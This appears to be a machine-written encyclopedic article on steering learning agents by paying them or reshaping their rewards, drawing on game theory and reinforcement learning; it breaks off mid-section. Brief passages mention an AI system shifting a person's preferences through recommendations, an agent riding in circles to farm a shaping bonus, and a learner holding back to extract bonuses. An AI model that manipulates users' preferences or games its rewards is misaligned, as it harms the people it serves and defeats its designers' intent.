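# Steering a learning agent by changing its rewards or preferences

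## How one agent can change what another is trying to achieve

In the study of learning and games, steering means changing an agent's rewards or preferences over time so that its behaviour moves to a target someone else has chosen. The principal, which may be a government, an employer, an online platform or a computer program, plans and makes these changes. The learner adjusts to the rewards it experiences and does not anticipate the plan. Research on steering comes from game theory, the economics of incentives and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards.

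Kung (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, describes a person who doesn't recycle bottles because sorting them is too much trouble. A small refund per bottle gets him to try. Sorting becomes easier with practice, and eventually he may continue without the refund. The government influences him by temporarily changing the reward for recycling, without ordering him to do it.

### The loop, and what the principal can change

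Most models of steering repeat one cycle, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, write out for the case of payments. In general terms it runs:

1. The principal chooses a change to the learner's rewards or preferences.
2. The learner acts.
3. Rewards arrive, with the change included.
4. The learner updates its way of choosing.
5. The principal observes what the learner did and chooses again.

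Models differ on whether the learner sees the change before it acts and on what the principal knows. Often the principal does not know what the learner values. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the principal has to learn about the learner from its observed behaviour while trying to shape that behaviour.

The most straightforward way to change what a learner is trying to achieve is to pay it. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a principal that adds nonnegative payments to what the players earn from a game. The players keep the money, so it matters how much the principal must spend. In many games, the average payment per round can shrink to zero.

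The principal can also leave the real reward alone and falsify the signal the learner receives. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) covers both payments and falsification with one model, in which a designer replaces the game's original losses and is penalized for departing from them. Where the game involves money, the designer can do this with taxes or subsidies. In rock-paper-scissors, it can make up a result and tell each player whether they won. A learner that updates only on the numbers it receives responds the same way in both cases, but only a payment changes the reward it actually gets. A false report can also lower the reported reward, which a nonnegative payment cannot do.

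An agent can also change another's preference parameter, which can leave both the outcome and the report of it unchanged. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) writes a person's reward as $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action taken and $s'$ the situation that follows. The parameter $\theta$, which an AI system's actions can influence, determines how the person values these. An evening of videos might score 1 for someone today and 5 after months of recommendations have altered their taste. A shift in $\theta$ is harder to value than a payment because it changes the preferences the learner would use to value it.

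### How learners turn rewards into behaviour

The simplest learner plays a best response, which is the action with the highest reward given what it currently believes the others are doing. A gradient learner changes its behaviour more gradually. It holds a probability for each action and, every round, shifts some probability towards the actions that gave higher rewards, by an amount that depends on a step size.

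Other learners come with a performance guarantee, and regret is the measure of it. Let $r_t(a)$ be what action $a$ pays in round $t$, and $a_t$ the action the learner took. After $n$ rounds its regret is

$$R_n=\max_a\,\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(r_t(a)-r_t(a_t)\bigr).$$

If the best single action would have earned 6 over $n = 10$ rounds and the learner earned 5, its regret $R_n$ is 1, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner's $R_n/n$ goes to zero as the rounds increase, on every sequence of payoffs, including one that an opponent designs to hurt it. No deterministic rule can achieve this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves it with an opponent that predicts the learner's next action and assigns a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to every other. The learner earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum.

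So no-regret learners randomise. The standard method, multiplicative weights, plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta U_a)$, where $U_a$ is the action's cumulative reward so far and $\eta$ is the step size. Hartline's bound implies that average regret is below 0.017 after 10,000 rounds with two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a well-chosen step size. Other versions of the method work for learners that see only the reward of the action they took.

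Multiplicative weights belongs to a wider class called mean-based learners, which mostly play whichever action has done best so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines a learner as mean-based if, over $T$ rounds, it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's cumulative reward trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

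A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. For every action $a$, the average gain from switching to any other action in exactly the rounds where the learner played $a$ goes to zero. One can build such a learner by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner uses multiplicative weights with step size 0.1 to choose between action A, which gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and action B, which gives 0.4. It sees both rewards every round and starts out equally likely to choose either action. Without intervention, it would gradually shift to A.

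The principal now adds a bonus of 0.2 to B, which brings B to 0.6. B's cumulative reward pulls ahead of A's by 0.1 each round, so after $t$ rounds the odds of B against A are

$$\exp(0.1\times 0.1\times t)=\exp(0.01t).$$

The odds in favor of the learner playing B are 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds and about 20 to 1 after 300, when it plays B roughly 95% of the time. When the bonus then ends, B's reward returns to 0.4 and B is again the worse choice. But B's accumulated lead shrinks by only 0.1 a round, so the learner keeps favoring B for another 300 rounds, until the odds return to even.

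In the first 300 rounds, the learner plays B about 235 times on average, and the principal gives the bonus each time, for a total of about 47. In the next 300 rounds, the learner plays B about as often, but the principal gives no bonus. The past rewards still influence the learner after they stop, and this effect accounts for about half of the B plays the principal gets.

The learner also has almost no regret. Always playing A would have earned 300 over the 600 rounds, and so would always playing B (180 with the bonus and 120 without it). The learner's expected earnings are within 0.05 of that. A no-regret guarantee compares the learner only with fixed actions over the whole history, so it doesn't rule out spending 300 rounds mostly on an action that has become the worse choice.

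How long the effect lasts depends on the update rule. Projected gradient ascent adds the step size times the payoffs to the probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In this example, it would raise B's probability by 0.005 a round until it reached 1 after 100 rounds. The remaining 200 rounds of bonus would have no further effect, and the learner would return to even odds 100 rounds after the bonus stopped. A learner that best-responds to current payoffs would switch to B as soon as the bonus started and switch back as soon as it stopped.

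This memory makes it harder for a principal to find out what the learner values. The principal can't simply raise the payment on B until the learner switches and read off the gap between the two actions because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain, the learner's choice today also reflects earlier payments. If the learner has so far out-earned every fixed action by some amount $K$, the no-regret guarantee does not constrain its behaviour for the next $K$ rounds. A principal that knows the learner's rule can exploit the same memory by paying first and benefiting later.

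### Where play settles

When several agents play a game, each one's rewards depend on what the others do, which affects which joint behaviours can last. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. One driver going while the other waits is a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver gains by deviating alone. There are two of these equilibria, which differ in which driver goes, and a third in which each driver independently goes with probability 1/11.

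A traffic light does better than independent randomising. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances, and each earns 0.5 on average. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so waiting is better than crashing. A driver who sees green knows that the other is waiting, so going is better than waiting too. The light is a correlated equilibrium, a rule for recommending actions that no player gains by disobeying.

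Learners can reach a correlated equilibrium without a shared signal such as a traffic light. Suppose we draw one round at random from the full record of a repeated game and recommend to each player the action they took in that round. A player with no swap regret would not gain by disobeying, because the two conditions are the same inequality. Hartline states that play has no swap regret exactly when the record of play is a correlated equilibrium. Ordinary no-regret play leads to a weaker condition, a coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires only that players would not gain by ignoring the recommendations and always playing one fixed action.

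Two drivers who take turns produce the same average frequencies as the traffic light, but their behaviour never settles because each switches every round. These theorems concern only average frequencies, so they are of little use to a principal that cares what happens in a particular round. They also don't guarantee a good equilibrium when a game has several. Zhang, Farina and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary learning dynamics often end in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium of the same game.

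The principal may also be a player and steer through its own moves. The benchmark is then the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy when the follower best responds to it. In the game below, the leader picks the row, and the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. A follower who works this out plays Left, and the leader gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to Up with probability just under one half. Right remains the follower's best response, and the leader's average payoff approaches 2.5, the Stackelberg value.

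A leader facing a learner does not have to announce its strategy. If it plays the same mixture every round, any no-regret learner will learn to play Right. Deng and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the learner's options, a leader can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round. It cannot average more than that against a no-swap-regret learner, or against any no-regret learner with only two actions, so 2.5 is the most it can average here. When the learner has three or more actions, there are games in which the leader can average more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner.

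*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) points out that a principal that knows the learner's payoffs can efficiently compute the right commitment. The paper also cites an earlier result that even approximating this commitment takes exponential time if the principal sees only the learner's decisions.

### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

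Some changes to a learner's rewards do not affect its behaviour. If the principal had added 0.2 to both A and B, the odds would not have changed. Similarly, in a game, a bonus that depends only on the other players' actions does not change a player's incentives. An observer can therefore infer at most the differences between a learner's payoffs from its behaviour, not their absolute level.

Where actions also move the learner from one state to another, as in a maze, the harmless changes take a less obvious form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

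$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any score attached to states, closeness to the exit for example, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. Programmers use such bonuses to speed up learning, a technique known as potential-based shaping. They do not change which policy is best, because the terms cancel along any path. Suppose a cell scores 0 and its neighbour scores 1. Stepping forward earns $\gamma$, and stepping back costs 1 one step later, which discounts to $\gamma$. The round trip brings nothing. Over a whole episode only a term for the starting state survives, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and that term is the same for every policy.

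A bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalize retreat lacks this property. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist with such a bonus learned to ride in circles to collect it instead of reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) that moving back and forth between two cells of a small maze would earn about as much as finishing it. The agent didn't learn the task in any of their 20 runs with that bonus.

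Ng, Harada and Russell also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can alter the best policy in some environment. According to Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, potential-based shaping still preserves the best policy if the potential changes during learning, as long as each move uses the potential in effect when the agent leaves a state and the one in effect when it reaches the next. In games with several agents, such shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

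A principal cannot use potential-based bonuses to change which policy is best for the learner, but the bonuses can still affect how the learner behaves during training. In a maze with lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

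### What "non-strategic" assumes

The learner in these models does not consider why its rewards change. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) defines a strategic agent as one that has some concern for its own payoffs and also responds to the payoffs of others, meaning that there is some game in which changing only the other players' payoffs would change what it does. Multiplicative weights does not meet the second condition. If the principal's stake in B doubles while the learner's rewards stay the same, the learner's choices also stay the same. A strategic agent might notice that the bonus appears only while it neglects B, and keep neglecting B in the hope of a larger bonus.

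A learner can be non-strategic without being crude. No-regret learners can also be strategic, since, as Hartline observes, a fully rational best response satisfies the no-regret condition. A theorem about all no-regret learners therefore covers some quite sophisticated agents, while a theorem about multiplicative weights covers only agents that follow that rule.

### Early work on incentives for adaptive agents

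In research on "policy teaching" and "environment design" from around 2008 and 2009, an interested party altered an agent's rewards or surroundings to change its behaviour, but the agent's preferences stayed fixed. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) lets those preferences change. Its agent holds a belief about the value of each action, and that belief can change only when the agent tries the action. Each round, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of believed value and incentive. It treats incentives as part of the environment and keeps them out of its beliefs, unlike the multiplicative-weights learner, whose running totals include every bonus. A payment therefore works only by getting the agent to try an action.

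An incentive in the first round can be enough to change which action an agent settles on. Suppose the target action has value 2, the alternative has value 3, and whichever the agent tries first rises to 10. Without an incentive, the agent picks the alternative and keeps picking it, since a later incentive of 2 is too small to make it switch. With an incentive of 2 on the target in the first round, the agent picks the target and keeps picking it after the incentive ends.

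If the principal has a fresh budget each round, the best policy is to put the whole budget on the target action every round. This gets the agent to choose the target as early as possible, and as often as possible over a fixed period. Even a principal with full knowledge of the agent could not do better. If another action still looks better to the agent than the target with the full budget added, the agent must try that action until it no longer does. The agent will do this anyway, so spending budget on that action saves no time. The result depends on the agent choosing consistently, and the policy can stop being optimal if the agent occasionally picks an action at random.

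A single budget for all rounds is much harder to manage when the principal wants the target chosen repeatedly. Suppose the budget is 1. If the rival action leads by exactly 1 and is about to improve, the principal can get only one selection, by spending everything now. If the rival leads by a steady 0.01, spending 0.01 per round gets 100 selections. Chen and colleagues proved that without knowledge of future values, no policy, even a randomised one that sees the agent's current values, can guarantee any fixed fraction of what a fully informed principal would achieve.

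Partial knowledge of the agent helps the principal decide how much to offer. In a two-round example, an established option is worth 1, and a new one is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 each time. The agent starts with one sample of the new option and afterwards judges it by the average of its samples. The principal has a budget of 1 and knows all of this except the value of the first sample. Its best plan is to offer 4/9 in the first round and whatever remains in the second, which gets the new option selected an expected 25/18 times, or about 1.39. Offering 1/2 would win the first round slightly more often, but the lower offer works better overall because an agent that accepts it probably drew a good sample, and because it leaves more money to keep the agent choosing the new option. Over three rounds, the principal does best by first offering about 0.37. It then offers 0.27 if the agent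 accepted and 0.54 if it refused, since a refusal suggests that the agent's sample was poor.

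## Paying learning players to reach a chosen equilibrium

Payments can also decide which of several equilibria a group of learners settles in, sometimes at very little cost to the principal. The usual example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare, which either can catch alone. The version in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* has these payoffs:

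| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag brings $p$ on average and hare brings $0.6+0.1p$, so stag is better only when $p$ is above two thirds. Two learners that start at even odds therefore move towards hare and end up with 0.6 each instead of 1. When Zhang and colleagues ran multiplicative weights on a slightly longer stag hunt, the learners reached the better equilibrium from only one of four starting points.

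### Promises that cost nothing

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) ask how little an outsider must pay to bring about a chosen outcome in a game whose rules it cannot change. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does, and the players trust it to pay. It cannot forbid actions or impose fines.

In their example, two users choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. A user alone on the fast provider gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both pick the same provider, each gets half what a lone user would get. The outsider wants them to split up, so it promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is then better for user 1 whatever user 2 does (13 against 4 if user 2 chooses fast, 6 against 2 if user 2 chooses slow). Slow is better for user 2 whatever user 1 does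 (4 against 3 if user 1 chooses fast, 12 against 6 if user 1 chooses slow). User 1 therefore chooses fast and user 2 chooses slow, so the outsider pays nothing.

An action is dominated if some other action always does at least as well and sometimes does better. A set of promises is a $k$-implementation of a target if players who avoid dominated actions are certain to produce the target, and the outsider then pays at most $k$ in total. For a single outcome $z$ of a finite game, the lowest possible $k$ is

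$$k(z)=\sum_i\,\max_{x_i}\bigl(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the other players do in the target. Each term is the most that one player could gain by abandoning the target alone. The outsider has to match that gain with money it really pays. Promises attached to other outcomes are free, because those outcomes do not occur, so the outsider can make them as large as it needs to.

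When both hunters go for stag, neither gains by switching, so the price of that outcome is 0. The price of getting the first hunter to choose stag and the second to choose hare is 0.9, because the first would gain 0.6 by switching and the second would gain 0.3. Monderer and Tennenholtz conclude that an outcome in which nobody randomises has a price of 0 exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that the promises are still risky, because a fault in the system could force the outsider to make payments it expected never to make, and players might collude to collect them. In the provider example, two users who both choose fast would receive a total of 16, including the promised payment, compared with 10 if they split up as intended.

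### From rational players to learners

Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the players have no regret when payments count as part of their rewards, meaning that each player's regret after $T$ rounds is at most some bound $R(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. The principal knows this bound but nothing else about how the players learn. It also knows the game, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and has a target equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It sets each round's payment rule before the players act.

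Steering succeeds if two quantities go to zero as $T$ grows. The first is the average payment each player receives, which excludes offers that nobody collects. The second is the directness gap, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurred and how often it occurs in the target equilibrium. When nobody randomises in the target, the gap is twice the share of rounds that end in some other outcome. For example, if the hunters fail to hunt stag together in 5% of rounds, the gap is 0.1.

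Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises almost solve this problem, but they leave ties. In some equilibria a player would do equally well with a different action, and a learner can go on playing that action forever without regret. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action. Player $i$ receives

$$p_i(x)=(d_i\cdot x_i)\Bigl(\alpha+1-\prod_{j\neq i}d_j\cdot x_j\Bigr).$$

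Here $d_i\cdot x_i$ is the probability that player $i$ plays its target action. The product is the probability that all the others play theirs, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one of them does not. A player who is on target thus gets $\alpha$ if everyone else is too, and $1+\alpha$ if someone is not. A player who is off target gets nothing. With these payments included, the stag hunt becomes:

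| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | $1+\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, $1+\alpha$ | 0.6, 0.6 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and once both choose it the principal pays each of them only $\alpha$.

In any one-move game, this rule makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\alpha$. If all the other players are on target, then because the target is an equilibrium, no alternative earns more in the game itself, and only the target action earns the bonus. If another player is off target, the payment alone is worth $1+\alpha$ to a player on target, while any alternative earns at most 1.

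### How quickly payments and misses shrink

The proof that steering works bounds how often a learner fails to play its target action. Let $\delta_i$ be the probability that player $i$ does not play its target action, averaged over the $T$ rounds. Each time the player misses, it earns at least $\alpha$ less than the target action would have earned, so its regret is at least $\alpha\delta_iT$. The players keep their regret small, which limits how large $\delta_i$ can be.

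Zhang and colleagues measure $R(T)$ relative to the largest reward possible in a round. If $\alpha$ is at most 1, no payment exceeds 2 and no reward exceeds 3, so a player's regret in ordinary units is at most $3R(T)$. The theorem uses the slightly looser $4R(T)$. Adding up over $n$ players gives

$$\sum_i\delta_i\;\le\;\frac{4nR(T)}{\alpha T}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},\qquad\text{where }\varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

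The chance that at least one player misses is at most the sum of the individual chances. The directness gap is twice that chance on average, so it is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. A player receives at most $\alpha$ in every round, plus 1 in rounds where someone else misses, so the average payment is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes both bounds equal to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

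The choice of $\alpha$ is a compromise. A constant bonus would shrink the directness gap faster, in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the principal would have to pay it forever. If the bonus were very small, learners could often miss the target and lose little by it, and the principal would have to compensate the players who stayed on target.

Suppose two players each have regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$. Then $\varepsilon=8/\sqrt{T}$, and the bound on both quantities is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.057 after a hundred million. A directness gap of 0.18 means that at most 9% of rounds miss the target. The most that one player could collect in total rises from about 180,000 to 5.7 million between those two points, because the bound on the average payment falls more slowly than the number of rounds grows.

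These bounds have to cover equilibria with ties, and tighter bounds hold in many games. In the stag hunt above, the payment promised to a lone stag hunter already makes stag better by at least 0.3, so the principal can set $\alpha$ to zero. The same argument then limits misses to a fraction $\varepsilon/0.3$ of rounds, which is under 3% after a million rounds, and the average payment is under 0.03.

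### Why a fixed total budget is not enough

Paying a fixed sum and then stopping would be even better for the principal, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed sum is enough for every group of no-regret learners. Their proof describes learners that would defeat any such plan.

Suppose two players get 1 each if both play B, ½ each if both play A, and nothing if they differ. The principal wants both to play B and has a total budget of $B_0$. For the first $B_0^2$ rounds, the players play any Nash equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included, so they have no regret. After that, they both play A whenever doing so is an equilibrium of the game with payments. When it is not, the principal must be offering one of them more than ½ to switch, and they play the combination of actions that collects the offer.

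The principal pays more than ½ in each of these exceptional rounds, so there can be at most $2B_0$ of them. Each adds at most 1 to a player's regret, on the scale used for $R(T)$. Since these rounds begin only after round $B_0^2$, total regret never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$, and the players count as no-regret learners. Yet both play A in all but at most $B_0^2+2B_0$ rounds. With a budget of 100, the principal could influence at most 10,200 rounds, about 1% of a million.

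The theorem applies to a principal that knows only a regret bound, and the players in its proof use a rule designed to resist steering. A principal that knows the players use a more ordinary rule may be able to stop paying. For example, it can pay two multiplicative-weights learners in the stag hunt until each hunts stag with probability above two thirds. Stag is then the better choice even without payments, so each further round makes both players more likely to choose it.

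### Games with several moves

Games such as poker and bargaining take several moves, and players often cannot see everything that has happened. A strategy in such a game specifies an action for every situation the player might be in. Under full feedback, the principal observes each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose. This is realistic in a setting Monderer and Tennenholtz describe, where users submit programs to a system and its administrator can read the code. Under trajectory feedback, the principal observes only the moves the players make. The two kinds of feedback are the same in a game with a single simultaneous move.

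With full feedback, Zhang and colleagues pay player $i$

$$\alpha\,d_i\cdot x_i+\bigl[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\bigr]-\min_{x_i'}\bigl[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\bigr].$$

The payment has three parts. The first is a bonus for following the target plan. The second, called "sandboxing", is what the player's plan would have earned if the others had followed the target, minus what it earned against their actual plans. This shields the player from the others' deviations. The second part can be negative, so the third raises the total enough that no payment falls below zero. The third part does not depend on the player's own plan, so it does not change the player's incentives.

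In the stag hunt, suppose the second hunter goes for hare. The difference to make up is 1 if the first hunter chose stag and 0.1 if the first chose hare. The third part subtracts the smaller of these, 0.1, in both cases. The first hunter therefore receives a payment of $0.9+\alpha$ for stag and nothing for hare, so the totals are $0.9+\alpha$ and 0.6. Stag is better by $0.3+\alpha$, the same as if the second hunter had gone for stag.

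Every player thus faces the incentives of the target equilibrium from the first round, whatever the others do, and the earlier counting argument applies. No payment exceeds 3. The average payment and the directness gap are both at most $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end.

### When the principal sees only what happened

The sandboxing payment depends on what the other players would have done in parts of the game that nobody reached, so a principal with trajectory feedback cannot calculate it. Such a principal can attach payments only to the endings of the game. Zhang and colleagues show that this restriction severely limits the principal if the payment in each round also has a fixed cap.

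One example is a stag hunt with $n$ players. Chance selects one of $n+1$ equally likely hunts, which are a lone hunt for each player and one group hunt. A lone hunter gets ½ for choosing hare and 0 for choosing stag, and everyone else gets 0. In a group hunt, the players choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. If all choose stag, everyone gets 1. Players cannot tell which kind of hunt they are in when they choose. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

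Suppose all the players are choosing hare and the principal wants to win one of them over to stag. There are only two endings where a payment would help:

- The player hunts alone and chooses stag. A payment of ½ here would be enough to offset the loss. But lone hunts are just as common in the target equilibrium, so the principal would go on making this payment forever.
- The player goes first in a group hunt and chooses stag, and the next player chooses hare. This never happens in the target equilibrium, so the promise would eventually cost nothing. But it happens only $1/n$ times as often as the player's lone hunts, so the payment would have to be about $n/2$.

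Whatever the cap, steering fails in a game with enough players. If the principal can pay at most 2 per round, eight players are enough, because the second payment would have to be 4. The learners in the proof have no regret at all. They choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium with the payments included, and otherwise play some other equilibrium. In every round, either they fall short of the best outcome or the principal pays an amount that does not shrink over time. The number of players needed depends on the cap, so the theorem does not rule out that a large enough fixed cap could work for a particular game.

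Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds. If no player has deviated from the target, the principal pays everyone a small bonus $\alpha$. If someone has, it pays a large amount $P$ to each player who has not deviated.

The proof is harder than before because the target action is no longer the best choice against everything the others might do. Each player's incentives match those of the target equilibrium only once the others are close to it. The large payment $P$ gets around this circularity. If two players stray in the same round, the second to do so gives up $P$, so this happens rarely among learners with little regret. A player who is tempted to stray therefore almost always faces others who are on target, in which case straying gains nothing in the game itself and forfeits the bonus.

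The average payment and the directness gap now shrink at different rates. Writing $\varepsilon$ for $R(T)/T$ this time, Zhang and colleagues bound the average payment by $8|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the directness gap by $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Misses become rare as quickly as under full feedback, but each one triggers a payment that grows with $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bounds depend on $T$ as follows:

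| Setting | Largest payment in a round | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-move games | constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Several moves, full feedback | constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Several moves, trajectory feedback | grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |

Halving the bound on payments takes 16 times as many rounds at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ and 256 times as many at $T^{-1/8}$. Zhang and colleagues summarise the trajectory case with only the payment rate, $T^{-1/8}$. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* compares methods only by directness gap, so it lists the same result as $T^{-1/4}$. Its own method has the same two rates up to logarithmic factors and does not require the principal to know the players' payoffs.

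The constants in the trajectory bound are very large. The theorem applies only when $\alpha = 4|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is at most 1. For a game with 100 possible endings and regret of $\sqrt{T}$, this takes more than six trillion rounds, by which time $P$ is 800. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to optimise such factors.

### Why mixed equilibria need recommendations

So far, no player randomises in the target equilibrium. The principal can therefore promise payments at no cost by attaching them to outcomes that do not occur in equilibrium. When players randomise, every outcome may sometimes occur, and the principal then has to pay what it promised.

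Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone can fail to steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise. In their example, two players get 1 each if their actions match and −1 each if they differ. The principal wants the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, in which both players toss a fair coin and their total averages 0. The proof uses players with no regret, who in each round play an equilibrium of the game with payments included and randomise only if every equilibrium requires it. If their actions match, they get a total of 2 rather than 0. To make them mismatch or randomise, the principal has to offer at least 2 for outcomes that then occur. The principal therefore can't bring both the players' average total and its own average payment down to zero.

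Adding a third player can give the principal a goal that may seem less contrived than making its players miserable. If this player has no choices to make and loses 10 whenever the other two match, the coin-tossing equilibrium becomes the best one for the group.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme avoids this problem by having the principal do the randomising. The principal draws a combination of actions from the target equilibrium, privately tells each player which action to take, and promises a large payment to anyone who obeys when somebody else does not. If no payoff in the game is larger than $M$ in absolute value, a promise of $2M+1$ makes obeying the best choice whatever the others do. When everyone obeys, the principal pays nothing. This works for any correlated equilibrium, including mixed Nash equilibria.

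In the example of the two drivers at the crossing, the worst payoff is −10, so the promise is 21. A driver who goes on green and crashes because the other ran a red light gets 11, compared with 0 for waiting. A driver who waits at a red light while the other waits at a green one gets 21, compared with 1 for going. Both drivers therefore follow the light whatever they expect the other to do, and the principal never has to pay.

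Zhang and colleagues extend this to learners by treating the recommendations as part of the game. In this enlarged game, following every recommendation is an equilibrium in which no player randomises, so the same payment rules apply, with somewhat worse constants. The principal can steer players to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a broad class that includes cases where the principal knows something the players do not and reveals part of it through its recommendations.

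With recommendations and full feedback, the principal can steer while it searches for the equilibrium that best serves its own objective, so it does not need to choose one in advance. The average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium then all shrink as $T^{-1/6}$.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the trajectory-feedback rule on four small games that researchers use as benchmarks:

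- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler can bribe an inspector over two rounds of bargaining
- Battleship on 2×2 grids with two shots per player, where losing a ship costs twice what sinking one earns
- Ridesharing, in which two drivers compete to serve requests on a road network.

The learners all used CFR+, a regret-minimising method developed for games like poker. For each game and each of several kinds of equilibrium, the researchers first computed the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In Kuhn poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, they instead chose the equilibrium that was best for player 1. The learners played 10 rounds without payments before steering began. The settings in the theorem were too extreme to use, so the researchers kept $P$ fixed and adjusted $\alpha$ according to how far the learners still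 were from the target. They tried four values of $P$, each twice the last.

The learners moved to the best value of the objective in all four games and for every kind of equilibrium. In most cases a $P$ of 8 or less was enough to bring them exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. A larger $P$ got them there faster but led to larger payments. Fixed payments worked in these games, although the theorem shows that for any fixed cap there is some game in which they fail. Every learner used CFR+, so the experiments do not test the theorem's guarantee that the rule works on any learner with low regret.

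## Steering players whose payoffs or learning rules are unknown

The payment rules in the previous section work only if the target is an equilibrium. A principal that does not know what the players value cannot tell which outcomes are equilibria, and it may not know how the players learn either. Most papers address one of these unknowns at a time. Some assume only that the players have no regret and try to discover their payoffs, while others take the payoffs as known and try to identify the learning rule.

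### Why a binary search misleads

The multiplicative-weights learner from the first worked example gets 0.5 from action A and 0.4 from action B. The principal wants to measure this gap of 0.1. It pays 0.5 for each play of B over 100 rounds, sees the learner move to B, concludes that the gap is below 0.5, and halves the payment for the next 100 rounds.

The payments of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 all exceed the gap, and B builds up a lead of 57.5 in cumulative reward during these tests. The next payment, 0.0625, is too small to make B the better action, but B's lead shrinks by only 3.75 over the 100 rounds. The learner still favours B by about 200 to 1, so the principal wrongly concludes that the gap is below 0.0625. After two more halvings, the principal's estimate is below 0.016.

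### Paying against the learner

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues replace the search with a zero-sum game in which the principal tries to minimize the learner's total reward and the learner tries to maximize it. The principal chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, with the payments averaging 1 across the actions.

Let $u_a$ be the learner's utility from action $a$, shifted so that the utilities average zero. If the principal pays $1-u_a$ for each action $a$, every action gives the learner a total of exactly 1. Under any other payments, some action gives more than 1, and the learner can choose it. The principal's equilibrium payment is therefore the negative of the learner's utility, plus a constant.

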